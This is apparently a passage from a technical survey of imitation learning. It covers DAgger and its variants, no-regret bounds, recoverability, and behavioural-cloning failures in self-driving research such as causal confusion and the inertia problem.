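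The handover is slow so that the states change little between rounds and each new policy trains on nearly the same states the next mixture will visit. Ross and Bagnell proved that, for a class of problems, the cost grows almost in proportion to T if α is on the order of 1/T² and the number of rounds is on the order of T² log T. For T = 100, ignoring constant factors, that is about 46,000 rounds of running the mixture and consulting the expert.

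Unlike forward training, SMILe can stop after any round. But at each step its final controller picks at random from all the policies it trained, with the most weight on the early ones. Ross and colleagues warn that some of these policies are worse than others and that the controller may be unstable. In a car, switching policies this often would be a problem even if average performance were good. Ross and Bagnell reported improved performance in two video games. The expert was a human in the racing game Super Tux Kart and a near-optimal planning program in Mario Bros.

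### SEARN

SMILe resembles SEARN, an earlier language-processing method that Daumé and colleagues built by combining search and learning. SEARN handles tasks such as labelling each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The state is the sentence and the labels chosen so far, and the action is the next label. The starting policy serves as the expert by looking up the correct labels, which are available only for the training sentences.

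In each round, SEARN runs the current policy on the training sentences. At every state the policy reaches, SEARN tries each possible label, lets the current policy finish the sentence, and measures how much worse the result is than with the best label. It then trains a new classifier on these measurements. The updated policy uses the new classifier with probability β at each decision and otherwise follows the old policy. The rounds continue until the updated policy rarely follows the starting one, which SEARN then removes.

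Unlike the cloning loss, these costs distinguish a harmless wrong label from one that ruins the rest of the sentence. But they are measured with the old policy making all the other decisions. If the new classifier makes two decisions in the same sentence, the second may arise in a situation the measurements never covered. The chance of this is at most β²T²/2, so a small β keeps it rare.

Daumé and colleagues proved that with β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, the final policy's loss exceeds the starting policy's by at most

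2Tℓ ln T + (1 + ln T) c / T,

where ℓ is the average cost-weighted error of the classifiers and c is the expected loss of the worst possible output. The first term grows only slightly faster than T. The number of rounds is another matter. Words in the handwriting data that Daumé and colleagues used had about eight letters on average, and T = 8 already calls for about 2,100 rounds. T = 100 calls for 9.2 million.

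They called these settings pessimistic because the proof allows for a new classifier that disagrees with the old policy at every decision, which rarely happens after the first round. In practice they chose β and the stopping point by testing on separate data. Trying every action in every state is harder to avoid. With text this takes only computing time, and letting the starting policy finish the sentence is often a good enough shortcut. A robot would have to return to the same state repeatedly to try each action, which is practical only in a simulator.

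### Experts who vary their actions

Forward training, SMILe and SEARN all need more than a fixed set of recordings. Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, written at the same time as Ross and Bagnell's work, examines what passive copying can guarantee if the expert sometimes acts differently in the same state. The paper uses rewards again, here between 0 and 1 per step, and assumes that the learner always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

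Their analysis gives the same limit of εT² for an expert who never varies, but a higher limit of 2√ε T² for one who does. The square root comes from dividing the states into two groups. A state is settled if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − δ. In all other states, the expert departs from the learner's action more than δ of the time. The overall rate of disagreement is ε, so these unsettled states make up at most a fraction ε/δ of the total. Ignoring the expert's occasional departures in settled states adds at most δT² to the loss, and the unsettled states add at most (ε/δ)T². The sum is smallest at δ = √ε, where it equals 2√ε T².

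A rare action can have a large effect on total reward. Suppose that pressing a button gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later step, and that a forgetful expert has a 1% chance of pressing it at each step. Over 100 steps, the expert earns 37.2 on average. A learner that never presses the button disagrees with the expert only 1% of the time but earns nothing.

An expert who knew what the button was worth would press it at the first step, and the recordings would show this clearly. Syed and Schapire proved a second limit that reflects the expert's quality:

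gap ≤ 4εT³ + Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the best possible expected reward and the expert's. If an optimal expert varies between two actions, both must be optimal, so the learner may settle on either. It will then disagree with the expert half the time and lose nothing.

The second limit, 4εT³, is lower than the first, 2√ε T², whenever the limits are useful, even though it contains the factor T³. The largest possible loss is T, so a limit is useful only if it is below T, which for both limits requires ε below 1/(4T²). With T = 10 and ε = 0.0001, a copy of an arbitrary expert may lose up to 2, and a copy of an optimal expert at most 0.4. Halving the second limit requires halving the error rate, whereas halving the first requires cutting it to a quarter. Syed and Schapire concluded that a good expert needs to give fewer demonstrations for the same guarantee.

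### What the error rate leaves out

The εT² theorem covers the worst case over everything the learner might do after its first mistake. Two learners with the same ε can behave quite differently off the expert's path, because ε counts only disagreements with the expert on that path. A network trained on Pomerleau's altered images can have the same error rate on the original images as one trained without them, and the theorem gives both the same limit. In many tasks, a mistake also does limited harm. The draft textbook suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can go on causing trouble, which may be much shorter than the whole run.

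Counting disagreements is also poorly suited to continuous actions such as steering angles, though it works for a choice between left and right. A predicted angle almost never equals the driver's exactly, so ε would be close to 1 even for an excellent copy, and the limit would be useless.

The theorem also does not explain where ε comes from. More demonstrations usually reduce it, but not always to zero. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider learners that cannot reproduce the expert everywhere, for example because a robot's sensors or body differ from a person's. Such a learner will make some mistakes no matter how many demonstrations it receives.

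Where ε does fall, how fast it falls may depend on T. Ten demonstrations of 100 steps contain 1,000 labelled states, while ten of 10 steps contain only 100. If ε were inversely proportional to the number of labelled states, it would be k/(NT) for N demonstrations and some constant k, and the limit εT² would become kT/N, which grows only in proportion to T. This assumption may be too optimistic, because neighbouring states in a run are often nearly identical, but the theorem does not rule it out. The theorem holds ε fixed while T grows, so it does not determine how many demonstrations a longer task requires. Foster, Block and Misra later studied that question in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

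## 2010 to 2019: DAgger and asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Forward training needs a new policy for every step, and SMILe produces a controller that switches between policies at random. Ross and colleagues released a simpler method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), as a preprint in 2010 and published it in 2011. DAgger trains one policy on the combined data from all rounds.

### The algorithm

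1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, let the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ perform the task. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the current learner does.
3. Record every state the mixture visits, and have the expert label each one with the action it would take there, whoever was in control.
4. Add these labelled states to D, which still holds those from all earlier rounds.
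5. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D, and return to step 2.
6. After N rounds, test the policies and keep the best.

With β₁ = 1, the first round is an ordinary set of demonstrations, and π̂₂, the policy trained on them, is a behavioural clone. The simplest version sets βᵢ to 0 in every later round, so the learner acts alone and the expert only labels. The expert's share of control, βᵢ, can also shrink gradually, for example by half each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

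Step 5 is the same supervised learning that cloning uses, except that the dataset contains different states. The method collects only states that the learner reaches in its training surroundings. In the corridor example, more rounds would not teach the robot about the crate unless somebody put a crate in the corridor during training.

### No-regret learning

The proof that DAgger works comes from online learning, the theory of making decisions round by round without knowing how later rounds will relate to earlier ones. In round i the learner commits to a policy π̂ᵢ, then sees a loss function ℓᵢ and pays ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ). An opponent may even choose the loss functions to cause as much trouble as possible. No learner can guarantee a low loss under these conditions, so the theory compares it with the best single policy it could have used throughout. The difference is the average regret,

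γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π),

and a no-regret algorithm is one for which γ_N falls to zero (or below) as the number of rounds grows.

Suppose the learner guesses a number in each round, and its loss is the squared distance to the true number, which alternates between 1 and −1. The best fixed guess is 0, which has a loss of 1 per round. A strategy called follow the leader always makes the guess that would have had the lowest total loss so far, which here is the mean of the past numbers. Starting from 0, it guesses 0, 1, 0, ⅓, 0, ⅕ and so on. Its average loss per round is 0.07 higher than the fixed guess's after 100 rounds, and 0.009 higher after 1,000.

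Follow the leader succeeds here because the squared loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. So after many rounds, one more observation barely moves the best guess. If the loss were a straight line, the best guess could jump from one end of the range to the other every round, and the learner could lose every time.

DAgger is follow the leader applied to policies, since retraining on the pooled data picks the policy that would have done best in all rounds so far. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the loss of π against the expert's labels on the states visited in round i. If the learner acted alone in that round, those are the states π̂ᵢ itself leads to. The loss it pays, ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ), is therefore its error on its own states, which is the quantity that behavioural cloning leaves uncontrolled. The best of the N policies does at least as well as their average, so

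min ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) = ε_N + γ_N,

where ε_N is the lowest loss that any single policy can reach on the pooled data. If the expert still takes some of the actions, the visited states differ slightly from the learner's own. The expert acts at least once in a run with probability at most Tβᵢ, so this difference becomes negligible once βᵢ is well below 1/T.

For a strongly convex loss, γ_N shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N. If each round supplies unlimited data, DAgger therefore needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, compared with T² log T for SMILe. With only a few runs per round, the basic proof requires on the order of T² rounds, though Ross and colleagues expected a finer analysis to reduce this to about T.

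Any other no-regret algorithm can replace retraining on the full dataset. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) mentions gradient descent, which developers often use for complex policies with a lot of data. The guarantee is relative to the policies available to the learner, so if none of them can fit the expert's labels on the pooled states, ε_N stays high. The proof also does not strictly cover the neural networks that most later work trained, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

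### Recoverability

A low error rate on the learner's own states is useful only if each error does limited harm. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost, from the current step to the end of the run, of taking action a once in state s and letting the expert do everything afterwards. The recoverability μ is the largest possible value of Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)), the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. The bound follows from moving the moment of takeover one step at a time:

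1. Consider a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. At t = 0 the expert acts alone, and at t = T the learner does.
2. Compare a handover after t steps with one after t − 1 steps. The learner controls the first t − 1 steps in both, so both reach step t with the same distribution of states. They differ only in who acts at step t.
3. If the learner would choose the expert's action, the two cost the same. If it would not, the later handover costs at most μ more. Let εₜ be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert in the state it reaches at step t. The later handover then costs at most μεₜ more on average.
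4. Moving the handover from 0 to T adds at most μ(ε₁ + … + ε_T), which is μεT, where ε is now the learner's average error rate on its own states.

The result is

C(π) ≤ C(π*) + μεT.

If the expert can undo any mistake with a loss of 1, DAgger's gap to the expert is at most εT. An example in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that cloning has no such guarantee, even on these easy tasks. The expert always stays in one state that adds no loss. Every other state adds a loss of 1 per step but has an action that leads straight back. A clone has never seen the expert take that action, so after one slip it may stay out of the expert's state for the rest of the run and lose on the order of εT². When the learner first reaches one of these other states, DAgger has the expert label it with the action that leads back. If the way back takes k steps, DAgger's loss is on the order of kεT.

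When the learner cannot recover from a mistake, μ is close to T and the bound returns to εT². The car in the ditch lost 37.2 on average over 100 steps. DAgger would record the driver's labels in the ditch, where no steering helps. If those labels are easy to copy, the car's error rate on its own states would be 0.63%, lower than its 1% error rate on the road, but it would still lose 37.2 on average. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) proves that in such tasks the loss can grow with T² even when the expert labels the learner's own states. To keep the growth linear, the error rate would have to fall in proportion to 1/T.

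Many irreversible accidents can still be prevented in their early stages, though. A car that drifts over several seconds passes through states near the edge from which a driver can still recover, and DAgger collects labels in those states. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that, even without recoverability, a variant of DAgger in which the expert labels whole runs needs no more data than cloning.

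### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues ran DAgger for 20 rounds on each of three tasks: the two video games already used for SMILe, with the same kinds of expert, and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, the track floats in space, so the kart could fall off anywhere. The learner was a linear function of the colours in a 25 × 19 image, and each round added about one lap, or 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 20 rounds, SMILe's controller still fell about twice per lap. DAgger's almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so a mistake did little harm and the task suited the method.

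In Super Mario Bros., the expert program could read the game's internal state, but the learner saw only features of the image. The score was how far Mario got in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger averaged 2,980 when the learner acted alone after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. It beat SMILe and every SEARN setting tested. The Mario trained by behavioural cloning often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and never demonstrated what to do right next to one. In DAgger's early rounds, the learner reached these positions and the expert labelled them.

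The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program read about 6,600 words letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%, about the same as the best version of SEARN. A wrong letter affects only a small part of the next input, so errors compounded little even without DAgger.

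All three learners were linear, and a linear learner often cannot match the expert everywhere. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) suggests that this limitation affects how much it helps to have the expert label the states the learner visits. In its tests on a grid world and a physical robot, such labelling could beat ordinary demonstrations when the model was simple, but ordinary demonstrations could do about as well with enough data and an expressive model such as a deep network.

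### A drone in the forest

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) reported the first test of DAgger on a flying robot. A 420-gram quadrotor with one forward camera flew through woodland at a fixed speed while a linear controller moved it left or right. Human pilots avoid trees early, so their recordings contain none of the hard turns a drone needs when it is already too close. In the later rounds, the drone flew itself and the pilot used a joystick to show what he would have done.

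Indoors, with plastic trees in 11 arrangements, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds. Outdoors, the final controllers produced these results:

| | Sparse area | Dense area |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | 1 per 12 × 12 m | 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | about 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Average distance per failure | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| The same, without failures due to foliage or the camera's narrow view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
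| Pilot, all failures | over 220 m flown without one | about 80 m |

Over 3.4 km of flight, the drone avoided more than 680 trees. In the sparse area, 29% of failures happened because the obstacle was outside the camera's view. The drone would swerve round one tree, see another, and swerve back into the first, which it could no longer see. More labels would not have solved this, because the controller had almost no memory of earlier images.

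The flights show that DAgger can work on real equipment. They are weaker evidence that it works better than cloning, because the cloned policy from the first round had trained on less data than the later policies. In the dense area, performance also fell slightly in the second round before improving in the third.

### Labels from people who are not in control

The drone's pilot could easily tell whether to turn left or right but found it hard to judge how far, because the drone did not respond to his joystick. He tended to turn too much, and the controller learned to do the same. Ross and colleagues added a line to the camera image that showed roughly where his command would have taken the drone. They also let him label the flight afterwards, from a recording played at a third of normal speed.

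Sharing control can cause a similar problem. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that when control switches at random between the person and the learner, the person feels a delay in the steering. People adapt to the delay by overcorrecting, which then becomes part of the training labels.

In human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the human expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The method adds only the expert's driving during these recoveries to the dataset. The learner is an ensemble of networks trained on the same task, and the spread of their outputs measures its uncertainty. The method records this uncertainty at each takeover and averages the last quarter of the recorded values to set a threshold above which a state counts as unsafe.

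Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a road with parked cars in both lanes. Each method began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the person's share of control fell. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times in 5,000 samples. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small to rank the methods. There is better evidence for the doubt threshold, since collisions in simulation were 12 times as frequent per metre when a run started in a state above it.

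In human-gated methods, the expert must watch the robot constantly and react in time. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that each robot therefore needs its own expert. A long intervention can also carry the robot into states that its own policy would rarely reach, which brings back some of the mismatch DAgger was meant to remove. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) raises the same concern, but notes that human-gated methods tend to work well in practice.

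*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) keeps the expert, rather than the learner, in control and adds random noise to the expert's actions. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the expert corrects for it. The training label is the action the expert intended, so the learner does not copy the pushes, whereas Pomerleau's network would have copied deliberate swerves. DART adjusts the amount of noise to match the trained policy's errors, so that the expert demonstrates recoveries from deviations similar in size to the policy's own.

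On simulated walking and running robots, DART's noise reduced the expert's total reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than cloning. However, random noise may be a poor substitute for systematic mistakes. For example, a network that turns left at every shadow would reach states that random noise might seldom produce.

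### Handing back control when the learner is unsure

DAgger also lets an untrained policy operate real equipment. The drone flew on a light tether, and the pilot took over or forced a landing when it was about to crash. The dataset therefore lacked some of the states that DAgger is meant to collect. Ross and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the region the pilot considers safe.

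SafeDAgger automates the takeover and needs fewer labels. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network to predict, without asking the expert, whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. When the network predicts that it will, the expert drives, and only those states are added to the dataset. Roughly a fifth of the initial examples exceeded the threshold and were classed as unsafe.

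Their tests used a racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks, and a rule-based program as the expert. SafeDAgger added 30,000 examples in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third. DAgger added the same number each round, drawn at random from up to 390,000 states. After the third round, SafeDAgger's policy drove perfectly on the test tracks, while DAgger's had improved more slowly. Even the cloned policy drove perfectly when the safety network could hand control to the expert, which it did 7% of the time on an empty road and 11% in traffic, but this requires an expert on standby after training.

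Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, object that a fixed limit on how far the learner's action may differ from the expert's is too strict on an open road and too loose beside a wall. The learner's action may also match the expert's by chance in a state unlike those it was trained on, which would leave the learner in control there. In EnsembleDAgger, the learner acts only if its action is close to the expert's and the networks in its ensemble also output similar actions.

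In a simulated pendulum-balancing task, the limit on disagreement alone let the learner keep control in scattered regions where its answer happened to match the expert's, some of them dangerous. With only the limit on doubt, it kept control near states the expert had labelled. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Menda and colleagues measured how much the learner's participation reduced the score during training. For the same reduction, the limit on doubt produced a better learner than the limit on disagreement. Using both limits protected the training runs most but improved the learner only slightly, in one of the settings. The method assumes that familiar states are safe, which is untrue where the expert regularly has to pass close to danger.

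*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) starts with a budget for human help. The robot requests an intervention when a state is novel or seems risky, meaning that the robot is unlikely to complete the task from there. Thresholds on the estimates of novelty and risk control how often it asks. The method therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are, as *Physical AI* (2026) observes of robots that request help. If a state looks familiar and the robot wrongly estimates that it is likely to succeed, it will not request help.

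### Weighing mistakes by what they cost

DAgger counts every disagreement between the learner and the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a car on a cliff road. If the car drives off the edge immediately, the expert's label for every later state is "go straight", which is easy to copy. The car therefore agrees with the expert almost all the time, and an algorithm that only counts disagreements may select this policy.

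Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records costs instead of labels:

1. Let the current policy perform the task up to a randomly chosen step.
2. Try an action there.
3. Let the expert finish the run, and record the total cost from the chosen step onwards.
4. Add the result to all earlier data, and train the next policy to choose actions with a low recorded cost.

This measures Q(s, a), the quantity in the definition of recoverability. After enough rounds, the gap to the expert is at most T times the average extra cost of the best available policy's choices on the pooled states. Suppose that policy errs in 1% of 100 steps, each of its errors costs 1, and the worst possible error would cost 100. DAgger's bound is 100 × 0.01 × 100 = 100, because μ reflects the worst possible error even if the learner never makes it. AggreVaTe's bound is 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1. *Convergence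 of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that DAgger is the special case of AggreVaTe in which the cost of an action is its distance from the expert's action. It also notes that AggreVaTe can outperform the expert if the learner's class contains a better policy.

Ross and Bagnell's case for AggreVaTe is theoretical, with no experiments. Each run of AggreVaTe yields one data point, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step, so they suggested training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. AggreVaTe also requires someone to score outcomes as well as show actions. On real equipment, the robot would have to try some actions before anyone could measure how bad they are.

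The recorded costs also assume that the expert finishes the run. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer one is safe. An expert can drive the short road quickly, so turning onto it has a low recorded cost, and the learner turns onto it even if it cannot stay on it. For learners that cannot match the expert, Ross and Bagnell propose reversing the roles, so that the expert drives to a random point and the learner finishes the run. The recorded cost of the short road then reflects how well the learner can drive it. The expert now only supplies useful starting states, and the method becomes a form of reinforcement learning.

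## 2016 to 2026: self-driving, from copied driving to simulation and reward

DAgger is hard to use on public roads because an unfinished policy must drive the car into trouble before an expert can label the correct actions. Developers already had large recordings of human driving, so they first tried to use these to create the missing examples of recovering from mistakes. Later they trained policies in simulators, which meant scoring the policy's driving as well as training it to copy human drivers.

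### Synthetic mistakes

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA trained a network to turn the pixels of one front-facing camera into steering commands, using a human driver's steering angle as the training signal. Pomerleau had computed the missing off-centre views for ALVINN. NVIDIA's team recorded them with two more cameras, mounted to the left and right of the main one, and adjusted the steering labels for these images to steer the car back to the centre.

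In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network for the self-driving company Waymo to plan a car's whole path, including its speed. The training data covered about 60 days of continuous human driving, or nearly 30 million examples. A separate perception system gave the network a view from above of an area 80 metres square, showing the lanes, traffic lights and intended route, with a box for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The network predicted the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a controller worked out the steering and braking.

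Pure cloning was still not enough. On a narrow street, for example, the clone would stop behind a parked car or hit it, even when there was room to pass.

A drawn view is much easier to alter than a photograph. Bansal and colleagues took recorded paths, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path from the original start through the new midpoint to the original end, so that the second half showed the car returning to the lane. They gave these altered paths a tenth of the weight of real ones in training so that the network would not learn to swerve.

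Some altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The team kept them because the recordings contained no collisions, and added penalties to the cloning loss to teach the network to avoid such paths. One penalty measured the overlap between the car's predicted position and the positions of other objects, and another measured the overlap with ground off the road. Both penalties depend on outcomes, as a reward does, but the network trained only on recorded and altered scenes, not on its own driving. In the final version, the team also switched off the cloning loss for a random half of the examples, which they called imitation dropout.

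They compared five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Training | Recovered from a bad starting position on a curve | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | never | hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck |
| With altered paths | half the time | hit it about half the time |
| With altered paths and penalties | half the time | hit it about half the time |
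| The same, with half the weight on cloning | always | hit it about half the time |
| The same, with imitation dropout instead | always | hit it 10% of the time |

All five versions could follow a lane and stop for signs and red lights. The final version was too aggressive behind a much slower car, and twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass. The percentages are rough because each situation had only 20 variations. The final version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, though Bansal and colleagues wrote that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

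The pure clone predicted the driver's path more accurately than the final version did on 10,000 held-out examples of human driving, but it never recovered from a bad starting position. A developer who chose between them by held-out error would have picked the clone.

### Causal confusion

A network can predict a driver's actions accurately from the wrong evidence. ChauffeurNet's inputs included the car's own recent positions. People slow down before they reach a stop sign, so the network could predict the stop from the slowing without using the sign. A network that learned to do this would never stop for the sign when driving, because the car would slow only if the network made it slow. Bansal and colleagues prevented this by hiding the past positions in half the training examples.

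*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studied this failure in general. It describes two cloned drivers, one trained on images of the windscreen and dashboard and the other on the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first clone learns to brake when the light is on, and the second learns to brake for pedestrians. Both have a low training error, but only the second drives well, even though the first was given more information.

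Training favours the shortcut because repeating the previous action is rarely wrong in recorded driving. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once a minute, for three seconds. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong on only two of every 600 decisions (0.33%), when the braking starts and when it ends. A policy that responds to pedestrians but misjudges 1% of images would score worse on held-out recordings, even though the first policy never brakes when it drives alone.

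De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out loss and the score.

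An earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, showed the same pattern. A clone that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. When driving, however, it covered only about half as much distance as the other clone and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4. Collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is the clearer result.

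Their remedy treats each input as something that may or may not have influenced the expert. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of causes. They trained one network with random sets of inputs switched off, so that it could act on any combination. The recordings alone could not reliably identify the right combination, so they tried two ways of getting further evidence:

1. Ask the expert what to do in states where the combinations disagree most.
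2. Let the policies act, and compare the total reward of each run.

On the control tasks, both methods identified the true causes. The first needed far fewer queries to the expert than DAgger, which took hundreds of labels to reach a similar score on the easier task and tens of thousands on the harder one. The second needed tens of runs and ended with better scores. In the Atari games, asking the expert did not help, but comparing total rewards did. A single score for a whole run contains much less information than a label for every step, but it was enough to choose between policies that the demonstrations could not distinguish. However, De Haan and colleagues had added the misleading input themselves and had not yet tested the remedy on realistic driving.

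Repeating the last action is a common enough failure that researchers have developed methods specifically to address it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents one that needs no contact with the expert or the environment beyond the original recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where a person was looking to guide the network towards the relevant parts of the image, and still describes causal confusion as a common problem.

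### When more recordings did not help

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) tested whether recording more demonstrations helps a clone that lacks examples. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded 100 hours of driving in one town by an expert program that could read the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The clone received a single camera image, the car's speed, and a navigation command such as "take the next right".

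They also created a benchmark called NoCrash, with 25 routes at each of three traffic densities. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a significant collision. Their best clone, trained on 10 hours of driving, had these success rates:

| Traffic | Training town, familiar weather | New town, new weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

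Driving in an unfamiliar town was only slightly harder when the roads were empty. Other vehicles and pedestrians added much more difficulty, perhaps because they can combine in far more ways than a few streets can.

Codevilla and colleagues compared clones trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. In most conditions, including dense traffic and new towns, 10 hours gave the best result. One reason was what they call the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light is almost always still waiting a moment later, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. Once the clone has stopped for any reason, it may never start again. The share of runs that failed this way rose with the amount of training data.

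A partial remedy was to train the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as well, which made it rely less on the measured speed. This raised the success rate in the new town with empty roads from 66% to 90%, though some cars still failed to start.

The extra hours added little variety. They all came from a town with 2.9 kilometres of road, and the expert never changed lanes or overtook. The clone reacted better to the car models and colours that appeared most often in the recordings. The experiment is good evidence that more of the same driving can make a clone worse, but it does not show how a clone trained on 100 hours from many cities would drive.

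The random seed used in training also affected how a clone drove. Of two clones trained on the same recordings, one tended to run into the back of other cars, and the other tended to stop until time ran out, even when there was no danger. Across 12 training runs, Codevilla and colleagues estimated a variation in success of up to 42% in dense traffic. Pretraining the network to recognise photographs reduced this only to 38%. Like the corridor demonstrations, these recordings did not determine many of the clones' choices, and chance in training settled some of them.

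### Three regimes of covariate shift

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. The learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can observe everything that influenced the expert, so no hidden cause is misleading it. The rule "repeat the last action" fails at the moments when braking begins. Cloning would therefore learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every state and a network able to represent the expert's policy.

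On this account, the problem is covariate shift. A limited learner makes its few errors at the worst moments, such as the start of braking, and each error then changes its next input. Spencer and colleagues agree that if a cause were truly hidden, cloning would fail however much data it had. They also assume that the data cover every state. This is a strong assumption, because a careful driver rarely brakes for no reason and so provides few examples of the brake light being on with a clear road ahead. If this account is right, a remedy only has to correct for the difference between the learner's states and the expert's, without identifying the expert's reasons.

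They sort imitation problems by how serious that difference is:

| Regime | Can the learner reproduce the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit the states the learner will reach? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | cloning with plenty of data |
| "Goldilocks" | no | at least occasionally | recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | no | not all of them | asking the expert again |

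In the easy regime, the error rate ε approaches zero with enough data, and so does εT². The "not required" entry assumes unlimited data, so it is of little use for predicting how a clone trained on a few recordings behaves in unfamiliar states.

In the Goldilocks regime, some error is unavoidable, but there is a limit to how much of it the learner can encounter. Let B be the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. If the learner errs in a fraction ε of the expert's states, it errs in at most Bε of its own. Each error costs at most μ, the recoverability, so cloning satisfies

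gap ≤ min(BμεT, εT²).

Suppose a human driver is near the edge of the road in one image in a thousand, and the clone is there in one in fifty. If no other state has a higher ratio, B is 20. For T = 1,000, ε = 0.1% and μ = 1, the limit falls from 1,000 to 20.

A simulator can reduce this further. Spencer and colleagues propose a method called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts):

1. Run the current policy in the simulator to find out which states it reaches.
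2. For each recorded state, estimate how much more often the learner visits it than the expert did.
3. Give each recorded example a weight equal to this ratio, and retrain.
4. Repeat, combining the losses from all rounds.

The few recordings made near the edge of the road now count 20 times as much. The simulator shows where the learner goes, and the old recordings supply the labels, so the expert does not have to label anything new. The gap is then at most μT(ε + γ), where ε is the error rate on the weighted examples and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. With exact ratios and the same ε of 0.1%, the limit in the example falls from 20 to 1. However, ε may rise, because a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere must lose some accuracy on the ordinary road to gain it at the edge.

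If the expert never went near the edge, the demonstrations contain no examples from there to reweight. In this hard regime, an error can lead to a state with no recorded label, and it becomes necessary to ask the expert for one, as in DAgger.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime, but they could not demonstrate ALICE's advantage on the usual benchmarks because cloning already did so well. With 25 expert runs, simple clones came close to the expert on nearly all of seven standard control tasks. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the clone scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. The worst result was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 against 4,186 and scores varied widely. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported that cloning performed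 poorly. With better optimisation and different networks, they got reasonable results from cloning.

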